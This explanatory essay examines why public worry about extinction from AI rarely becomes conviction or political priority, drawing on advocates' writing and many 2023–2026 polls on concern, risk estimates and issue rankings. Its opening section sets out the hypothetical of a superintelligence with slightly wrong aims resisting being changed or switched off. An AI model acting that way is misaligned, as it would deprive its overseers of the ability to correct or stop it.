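# Public concern about existential risk from AI, and why it is hard to turn into conviction

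## What is the puzzle, and what could explain it?

Public concern about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry, among people outside the field, that AI could end the human species or permanently ruin its future. In polls, large shares of respondents agree that AI might threaten human survival. Yet few of them name AI among the leading problems of the day, and advocates' arguments often have little effect on them. For more than a decade, advocates have tried to turn concern into conviction, a belief firm enough to change how someone votes, gives money or deals with a government. They have mostly failed, and they disagree about why.

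An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, for instance if people survived but lived under a tyranny they could never overthrow. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and several companies say they are trying to build one. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

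The basic worry is that people could lose control of an AI whose aims are slightly wrong. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they like, rather than writing in goals line by line, and nobody can yet check reliably what aims the training has left inside. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in its *Book Review* of a recent work on the subject, describes the current method as adding superficial tendencies towards compliance along the way. That may be enough while the system is weaker than its makers. But a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would have a reason to stop people from changing it or switching it off, since a system that is off achieves nothing, and it would probably be good at stopping them. The change might also come fast. In an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, reproduced in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, the philosopher Toby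 Ord recalls that the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in 2017, going from novice to grandmaster in four hours. If people lost control of a system that improved that fast in every field, they might not get a second chance.

### A decade of warnings

The warning reached a wide public in 2014. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which sold unusually well for such a dense book. The same year, Elon Musk described AI as humanity's biggest existential threat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, gave the worry a technical authority that the others lacked, and published his own book on it, *Human Compatible*, in 2019. The warning also appeared in popular writing such as *The AI Revolution*, a long essay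 on the blog Wait But Why. When readers discussed the essay on an Effective Altruism forum, one summed up the reaction as mostly positive and "pretty shocked".

Alarm about existential risk from AI did not spread very far, and some of the people who felt it wondered why. *MIRI strategy*, an early thread on the forum LessWrong, asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, did not explain its case in clear English and get as many people as possible to read it. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why there was never a television panel on AI safety when journalists are comfortable covering wars, pandemics and wildfires.

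The clearest statement of the puzzle came from an outsider, Otto Barten, a physicist, engineer and climate activist from the Netherlands. In December 2019 he posted *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks*. He had become convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full breadth of human ability, was a realistic possibility between 2030 and 2050, and that it could soon become far smarter than people and then wipe them out. He thought even a safe version might do so if somebody gave it a faulty goal or removed the safeguards. In a forum comment written no earlier than late 2020, Barten noted that several best-selling books on the subject had been followed by neither general alarm nor political discussion. He did not understand why this "paradox" existed and wanted to know how to fix it.

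Barten wanted it fixed because he thought a convinced public would pay for far more safety research and might push governments to regulate. He acknowledged that public pressure could delay the benefits of AI, which might be enormous, and could make researchers more secretive and less willing to work with safety specialists. But he thought the danger outweighed the delay, and that safety work was in any case too small to succeed in time without political attention. He went on to found the Existential Risk Observatory to inform the public debate. In July 2022, in *Please help us communicate AI xrisk. It could save the world*, he asked others to start ten or fifty bigger organisations.

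The two best-known appeals came the following year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made current AI possible. The statement did not persuade everyone in the field. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter published a week later by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the writer said they did not get it and called for a conversation about realistic risks.

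Since then the appeals have turned into campaigns. Barten and his colleagues placed articles in *TIME* and organised debates with members of parliament. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and that October another open statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Protesters have stood outside company offices. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, is doubtful about the protests because a hedged demand, such as asking each chief executive to promise to pause if all the others do, "can only rally so many people".

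### Five things that "caring" can mean

Barten's paradox looks less strange once one asks what the missing alarm would have consisted of. People who say that the public does or doesn't care about AI risk may have any of five things in mind:

1. Having heard the argument, as opposed to having seen a film about robots.
2. Feeling concern. Concern is what people report when asked whether a risk worries them; it implies neither a high estimate of the risk nor a wish to act.
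3. Giving a high risk estimate, which is the probability a person assigns to an outcome such as extinction caused by AI.
4. Ranking the issue high among the problems that matter to them. Pollsters' word for this is salience.
5. Acting, for example by signing a petition, writing to a representative, protesting or voting on the issue. Getting people to do so is mobilisation.

People can be frightened of superintelligence and still think the overall risk is low, because their risk estimate is several guesses multiplied together. One reader in the discussion of *The AI Revolution* admitted that, before reading the essay, they had believed superintelligence would probably wipe everyone out if it ever came, but that it was unlikely to come.

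Joan, a hypothetical bus dispatcher in her fifties, has heard a long radio interview with Hinton and could repeat the gist. When a pollster asks whether she worries that AI could end humanity, she answers "somewhat", and she means it. Pressed for a number, she gives one chance in five that superintelligence arrives in her lifetime, three in ten that people lose control of it if it does, and three in ten that everybody dies if they lose control. Multiplied together, these give 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, a little under 2 per cent. Asked for the most important problem facing the country, she names the price of housing, and then the state of care homes, because her mother is in one. On Saturday, a volunteer outside the library asks her to sign a petition against superintelligence, and she does so in ten seconds.

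Joan has heard the argument, feels concern and has signed the petition, but she does not rank the issue high. She would count as worried in a poll about worry and as indifferent in a poll about priorities. A person can take one of the five steps without having taken all the earlier ones.

Whether Joan has also taken the third step depends on what counts as high. Barten suggested that any existential risk above some threshold, say 1 per cent, is too much, and that above that, it may hardly matter whether the true figure is 10 or 15 per cent. By that standard, Joan already accepts the argument's premises but hasn't drawn its conclusion. Her estimate of 1.8 per cent, applied to eight billion people, amounts to about 144 million expected deaths. Most people do not multiply small probabilities by the world's population, though, and it is unclear whether a campaigner who wants Joan to rank housing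 lower would have to change her estimate, her feelings about it, or neither.

### Five explanations

Where people stall among these steps, and what gets them moving again, should depend on what is holding them back. One possibility is message difficulty, meaning that the claim is hard to convey or accept no matter who makes it. Even a sympathetic reader may find it embarrassing. The doctor and journal editor Euan Lawson (2025), in a review that shares its title with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, confessed that he almost blushed to write the message down because it seemed so melodramatic. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, discusses the related idea that people struggle to believe in a disaster that doesn't follow a familiar pattern, even after it has begun, as passengers did on the *Titanic*. If message difficulty is the main obstacle,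 even a skilled and trusted speaker, such as a Nobel laureate, should shift people's views only slightly, and little more than a nervous volunteer would.

Another possible explanation is advocate competence, meaning that results depend on how well advocates choose their words, speakers, audiences and tactics. The complaint in *MIRI strategy* was of this kind, and its proposed remedy was to write the case plainly, test two versions on the intended readers, fix whatever they find unclear or unconvincing, and repeat until the text stops improving. If this explanation is right, results for the same claim should differ greatly between speakers and between wordings. But it is easy to change the claim as well. If a message about near-term harms (those present or close at hand, such as lost jobs or the local effects of data centres) does better than one about extinction, the reason may be that people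 find its claim easier to accept, rather than that its advocates argued better.

Both of these accounts assume that the public has heard the argument, which may not be true. Reach is the share of an audience that has encountered the argument, whether or not they accepted it. The Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* argues that reach is low, and that even people who think they know the case have picked up only a few stray sentences, much as everyone "knows" the *Odyssey*. Barten, by then director of the Observatory, argued that nobody solves a problem they do not see, and blamed low awareness for the failure of bills such as California's SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Low reach is the most hopeful of the five accounts because it predicts that people will be persuaded once they hear the case. In *The Social Alignment Problem*, a computer enthusiast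 worn out by arguing with opponents online describes raising the subject with friends who had no technical background. They agreed at once and finished some of the arguments for him, though friends are a sympathetic audience.

Reach depends partly on the choices of advocates, some of whom kept quiet on purpose. According to *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, the rough consensus within effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the field's money and staff, was that blunt talk would cause havoc. A commenter on *Expanding the number of people aware of (and ideally, working on)* the problem was comfortable with people talking to close friends but urged them to be very hesitant about large communities, because a bad first impression could be extremely hard to undo.

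Lawson opened his review with a different difficulty, which was that a lot else was going on. He listed the decline of the health service, a recent pandemic, war in Europe, devastation in Gaza, the advance of authoritarianism, and, behind them all, the climate. If competition for attention is the explanation, people will believe in the risk from AI without making it a priority. An argument could double Joan's estimate of the risk and leave housing where it was on her list of concerns. A better argument would not help much, because she did not doubt the first one.

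The remaining possibility, and the one advocates like least, is that the case is not strong enough to convince and the public has judged it about right. Some informed people hold versions of this view. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is sympathetic to the worry, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of the same name, he doubted whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He also suspected that the scenario in which self-replicating machines cover the earth within hours leaves out practical bottlenecks. Years earlier, a commenter in the *MIRI strategy* thread had objected to the idea of a pamphlet for the public. He wrote that most AGI researchers already accepted that a powerful, self-modifying system could be dangerous, and that the disagreement was over how likely the danger was. He thought MIRI should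 answer the researchers who had proposed safer designs before it turned to anyone else.

If the case for existential risk from AI is weak, the shifts in opinion it produces should shrink when people hear the counterarguments. But a skilled opponent can also shrink the shift produced by a sound argument, so a better test is how much of the shift remains when both sides argue equally well.

The five explanations can all be partly true, and a single result will often fit several of them. In an early experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, about three thousand of his readers each read one of five essays, four about AI risk and one about something else. Alexander reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and that the four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another. Message difficulty and a weak case would both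 produce a small shift, and the experiment could not separate them because readers saw no rebuttal. The similar scores count somewhat against advocate competence, although four long essays for one blog's audience cover very little of what an advocate might try. The experiment provides almost no evidence about reach, because only about 2 per cent of the readers had never heard of the debate.

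## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Within about a month in the autumn of 2026, three pollsters put the share of American adults who take the danger seriously at 73, 63 and 33 per cent. The pollsters asked different questions, which probably explains the gap, since opinion is unlikely to have swung by forty points in that time.

The highest figure is in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September. Thirty-eight per cent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent had little or no concern. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought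 it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. The lowest figure is from the most recent survey, which ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos conducted from 9 to 13 October among 2,545 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction.

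The three results are nearly the same if only the most alarmed answers are counted. Thirty-eight per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned, 37 per cent of Public First's chose "significant" or "almost certain", and 33 per cent of Ipsos's chose "high". Most of the forty-point gap between the headline figures arises because the larger ones include people who gave middle answers. The match may be partly luck, since a person can be very concerned about a risk they consider small.

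In polls that ask whether AI is likely to end humanity, between about a quarter and a half of respondents say it is. YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to the blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) by SmarterArticles. But when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Registered voters differ a little from adults in general, but hardly enough to halve the figure. The wording may explain some of the gap, since "destroy" can mean ruin as well as make extinct.

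Public First found similar levels of concern when it put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In all six countries, including the United States, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In France, 62 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and only 6 per cent ruled out any danger, while Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried, the technology site Clubic reported in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. Seventeen per cent of Americans thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 per cent across the six countries.

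In an online survey of 1,800 adults in Russia from 3 to 6 November 2026, the firm Russian Field asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent answered "definitely justified", 41 per cent "rather justified" and 31 per cent some form of "exaggerated", according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). The question was about loss of control, a milder outcome than extinction.

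The older surveys varied just as much. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, but only 22 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. In the summer of 2024 the same organisation asked 1,452 Britons to write down the three things most likely to make humanity extinct in the next century. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) estimated from the replies that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear or similar weapons. A year later YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 American citizens a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three. Sixteen per cent picked AI, fewer than picked nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic or an asteroid.

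| Type of question | Pollster, place and date | Question in brief | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Agreement | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 59% agree | Rethink Priorities |
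| Agreement | Russian Field, Russia, November 2026 | Are fears of AI escaping human control justified? | 18% definitely, 41% rather | Komsomolskaya Pravda |
| Likelihood | Public First, US, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Likelihood | Public First, six countries, September 2026 | The same | 55–65% at least moderate | Irtafax |
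| Likelihood | YouGov for Yahoo News, US, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| Likelihood | Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, US, October 2026 | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |
| Likelihood | The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
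| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Choice from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | Which causes of extinction are most likely? (up to three) | 16% pick AI | YouGov |
| Open answer | Rethink Priorities, Britain, July–August 2024 | Which three things are most likely to cause extinction within 100 years? | 9% name AI | Elsey and Moss |

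Joan, the bus dispatcher who puts the risk at a little under 2 per cent, could answer nearly all of these questions honestly and be counted as worried in some polls and unworried in others. She is somewhat concerned, so she belongs to Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. She would probably agree with the 2023 statement, and might well call a 2 per cent chance of extinction a moderate risk. But she would not call extinction likely, and if she were asked to name threats to humanity without a list to choose from, she might name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic rather than AI.

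### What moves the figure

Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems *could potentially threaten* humanity's survival, a wording so hedged that Joan can say yes with almost any estimate above zero. The 2023 statement required no estimate, and anyone who thinks a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction deserves a government's attention can agree with it.

Some of the 59 per cent probably also comes from agreement bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. This statement was easy to agree with because it lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and few people would oppose reducing a risk of extinction. Russian Field offered "justified" and "exaggerated" as equal alternatives and still got 59 per cent, so agreement bias may not fully explain the result, though the Russian respondents were judging a weaker claim.

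People seem more likely to report concern about AI when a pollster asks how concerned they are than when they choose from a list of feelings. Two American polls, only days apart in the spring of 2026, give an idea of the difference. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults how concerned they were about AI in general, and 80 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2026) let people tick as many feelings as they liked from a list about advances in AI, and 47 per cent ticked "concerned".

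Words such as "moderate" and "significant" have no fixed size either. A 40 per cent chance of rain might be called moderate, but a 1 per cent chance of a plane crash would be appalling. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans for a number. Elsey and Moss report that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was around 15 per cent, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. So half the respondents gave roughly 15 per cent or more, while only 22 per cent of Americans called extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. The longer period may explain part of the difference, but it still seems that many people who would write "15 per cent" would not call that moderately likely.

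Public First's question had no time limit, so someone who expects machines to replace humans thousands of years from now can call our destruction by AI almost certain without worrying about it. A limit of 50 years excludes such people from the count, along with those who, like Joan, doubt that superintelligence will arrive in their lifetimes.

The figure drops furthest when the survey doesn't mention AI. In 2023, 17 per cent of Britons picked AI from a list that YouGov showed them, nearly twice the share who wrote it down unprompted a year later. Prompting may have a larger effect than this gap suggests. Elsey and Moss point out that almost all their respondents gave three answers, whereas YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average, so most causes should have scored higher in the open version. Climate change did, rising from 38 to 58 per cent, but AI fell. Elsey and Moss guess that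 people either don't think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, or think of it but keep quiet because it could look silly. The first explanation would suggest that warnings about AI may not be reaching enough people. If people are censoring themselves, the problem is closer to the embarrassment that Lawson confessed to, and better publicity would not solve it. Both surveys came well before the public warnings of September 2026, so an open question would presumably produce a higher figure today.

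Respondents who fear for human survival may also have a different danger in mind from the one that worries advocates. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same order of worries in a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most feared that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more feared that people would misuse them. Since most people have both fears, the 33 per cent understates how many worry about AI acting alone. But Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not measure how many Americans accept the argument about loss of control.

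Support for halting AI development is just as sensitive to how the question is asked, and depends on whether the pollster offers a milder option. Public First gave Americans a choice between pausing, on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of significant benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. In Britain, Opinium found that 37 per cent wanted a pause until stronger safeguards exist and another 18 per cent wanted to stop altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. A majority of Americans, 64 per cent, think AI is developing too fast, as Scripps News reported in *Most Americans think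 artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

### Trust in the companies

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45 per cent had no trust in them at all, 29 per cent had not much, and only 3 per cent had a lot. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 why companies encourage people to use AI. Big majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. In September, 73 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

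In Public First's American sample, about half thought that industry leaders who say AI could kill everyone believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. French respondents split almost identically over warnings from laboratory employees. Given the public's low opinion of the companies, a good many people must distrust AI executives but believe them on this subject. That is reasonable, since a company has little obvious to gain from announcing that its product might kill people.

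Distrust may also increase the share of people who say AI threatens human survival. Someone who thinks a handful of executives want power whatever the consequences has reason to fear for humanity, even without an opinion on whether an AI's aims can go wrong. That would help explain why fear of people using AI is more common than fear of AI itself.

### Party and age

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to be uneasy about AI. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 per cent of Republicans, 85 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of Independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. CBS News also found in September that worries about AI harming people were not closely related to party.

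Democrats and Republicans diverge on stronger answers. In Ipsos's October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 per cent of Independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI in general "very serious". Public First found that 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the breakdown given in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), most of that difference came from the 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters who called the risk significant, while 17 per cent of each group called it "almost certain".

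The divide between liberals and conservatives is recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent in September 2026. Trump called the extinction warnings a hoax that month. He may have kept conservatives from growing more worried, but their concern was still about the same as in 2023.

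One apparent exception is YouGov's August 2025 poll, in which 18 per cent of Republicans but only 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI from a list of likely causes of extinction. But respondents could pick only three causes, and 56 per cent of Democrats used one pick on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. Elsey and Moss suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and much less likely than others to name climate change. Lists that limit the number of picks are therefore a poor guide to which party's supporters worry more about AI.

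Age shows no consistent pattern either. Americans under 30 were about twice as likely as those over 65 to pick AI from YouGov's list (21 per cent against 11). In Russia, older people were more worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 saying fears of losing control were justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30.

### How much of it is belief?

One way to find out whether people mean an answer is to see whether their other answers fit it. Often they fit badly. In October 2025, 53 per cent of American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Two months earlier, only 16 per cent had picked AI from the same firm's list of likely causes of extinction. If the two samples are comparable, at least 37 per cent of Americans would call destruction by AI likely and then leave it off their list. They were not short of space, because those who gave an answer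 picked only about 2.3 causes on average. Some may have thought nuclear war and climate change likelier still, which would be an extraordinarily gloomy view of the future for a third of the country to hold. (A few answers in such surveys are presumably jokes: 3 per cent picked a zombie apocalypse.)

Ipsos's October poll contains a similar mismatch. A third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, but only 17 per cent said AI was "extremely bad" for society, and half said it was good for them personally. These answers can be reconciled if people were thinking of AI in twenty years when they judged the risk of extinction and of AI today when they judged its effects. Public First's results are harder to reconcile. Since 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48 per cent wanted a pause, at least 15 per cent saw the risk and did not choose the pause.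 Some of them may fear that another country would keep developing AI. Nearly half of Trump's voters said America should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Dislike of AI is widespread and may explain some of the concern in these polls. In June 2026, 52 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent were very concerned about AI in general in March, and the same share were very concerned about human survival in September. Perhaps they were largely the same people expressing the same feeling. But a general dislike cannot explain why respondents in the Ipsos poll distinguished so sharply between dangers. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per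 cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. Extinction was well below these at 33 per cent, as one would expect if people were giving the question some thought.

Most people probably consider extinction by AI possible, since so few rule it out under any wording of the question, and roughly a third seem to be alarmed by it. Many of the others probably have no settled estimate and form one on the spot from a general unease and the question's wording. Advocates may not need them to settle on a higher estimate, because the most common figure Americans gave Rethink Priorities, about 1 per cent, is already at the level of risk that Barten suggested was too high.

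## Why do so few people rank AI as a top issue?

In The Argument's poll from the summer of 2026, 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain found that 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. That is about 93 per cent of those who thought extinction was likely (25 out of 27).

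Two per cent of voters, or roughly 60 of the 3,008, both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. Another 4 per cent named AI but did not think extinction likely, so most people who named it were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

It is more surprising that the two answers were so weakly related. About 7 per cent of voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Two per cent of all voters gave both answers. If the answers were unrelated, the expected figure would be 1.6 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the 6 per cent who named AI.

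These percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the overlap could be anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent. The 93 per cent is still fairly safe, since between 89 and 96 per cent of voters who expected extinction must have named something other than AI. Other comparisons are less certain. At one end of the range, slightly more than half of those who prioritised AI would also have expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction could be anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to name AI.

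### How low AI ranks

Other pollsters found similar results in the months before the warnings of September 2026. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 per cent of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and 3 per cent the second biggest. That combined 4 per cent put AI level with taxes and drug abuse, while 46 per cent named the cost of living. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), 1 per cent of 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress. Almost every issue does badly when people can pick only one. In the same poll, housing, which Joan the bus dispatcher named first, also got 1 per cent, and the war with Iran, then about three months old, got 2 per cent.

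The pattern also appears in Europe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand safeguards on AI, carried out the survey. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although in various polls around 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

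Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most people see AI as one of several things that make life harder and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. If so, a ranking of issues will miss some of the worry about AI because people will count it under another issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. In Echelon's poll, he might well have chosen "jobs and the economy", but someone who feared extinction from AI would have had no similar heading to choose.

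### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2023, 72 per cent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, 21 per cent worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. Wilson, who quotes these figures in *Effective AI Outreach*, thinks they make no sense. He argues that if 22 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, at least 22 per cent should have been worrying a lot.

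I would expect the 50 years to matter, though.

Only 9 per cent thought extinction that likely within ten years, close to the share who worried a lot. The two groups may not be the same people, but a sixty-year-old who expects the disaster in 2070 has little reason to worry a lot about it.

Rethink Priorities then showed a new sample the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. About 31 per cent disagreed with it, and researchers sorted their written explanations by theme. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36 per cent of those who disagreed thought other problems mattered more, and they mentioned climate change particularly often. Another 23 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent thought it was not a threat yet, including one person who could not get Siri to take down text messages reliably. About 9 per cent trusted people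 to keep AI under control, and a similar share pointed to its benefits.

About 11 per cent of the whole sample gave other priorities as their reason for rejecting the statement, and only 7 per cent said they did not believe in extinction from AI. The statement's wording probably inflated the first figure, because people told that AI belongs alongside nuclear war are likely to compare the two. Several respondents objected only to the comparison, and Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI.

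### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The "finite pool of worry", a phrase the psychologist Elke Weber applied to climate change in 2006, is the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one fear grows, others shrink. This sounds plausible. In WSVN's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*, a 65-year-old voter in Georgia complains that "We can barely afford anything", and she may have no worry left for superintelligence.

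The pandemic was a good test of the idea, and the results counted against it. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed a panel of Britons in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, Weber among them, later found that when people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change but were no less worried about it. Concern has also held up over a longer period. In the autumn of 2025, 35 per cent of American voters called global warming very important to their vote, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*. That was three points more than in 2014, despite a pandemic and a surge of inflation in between.

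Voters in 2026 also did not have a fixed amount of importance to divide among issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, which could not happen if rating one issue higher meant rating another lower. Even during an unpopular war and with prices rising, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about AI and human survival.

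Other problems don't seem to stop people worrying about AI, but they do take its place on lists of top issues. When a pollster asks voters for their two top issues, the cost of living is often one of them. This is a problem for a campaign that works by making people more worried, because its success might never show up in the rankings.

Climate change shows how hard it is for an issue to become a top concern. It has had decades of publicity, and scientists agree about it far more than they do about the risk from AI. Yet UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that it came last of the 11 topics in Gallup's October 2026 survey, with 29 per cent of registered voters calling it extremely important. A low rank for AI is therefore weak evidence that the public has not heard the case for concern, or that its advocates have argued it badly.

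### Too far off, or out of anyone's hands

There is better evidence that people rank AI low because its dangers seem far off. Discussing The Argument's poll, Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. Jain compared this to the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls taken beforehand gave little indication of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections, because opinion collapsed only after the Court ruled.

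The war with Iran fits this account too. It was thousands of miles away, but it raised the price of petrol, and by October about two-thirds of voters counted it among their top issues. Extinction has no such early effects on people's daily lives. Job losses from AI or a nearby data centre may make AI feel more immediate without making extinction feel any nearer.

Many of those who answered "not yet" in 2023 also seem to have assumed that a future danger from AI needs no attention now. Rethink Priorities was struck by how rarely they explained why. They may have thought there would be time to respond later, which is reasonable only if the danger comes slowly.

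Powerlessness is a less convincing explanation, at least in its simplest form. Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." But voters rank problems like war and the price of eggs high, even though an ordinary voter can do no more about those than about AI. Americans also haven't given up on controlling AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

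Voters afraid of superintelligence had no obvious party to vote for, whereas those angry about the war could vote against the president's party. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Candidates had little reason to offer worried voters a choice while so few voters asked for one.

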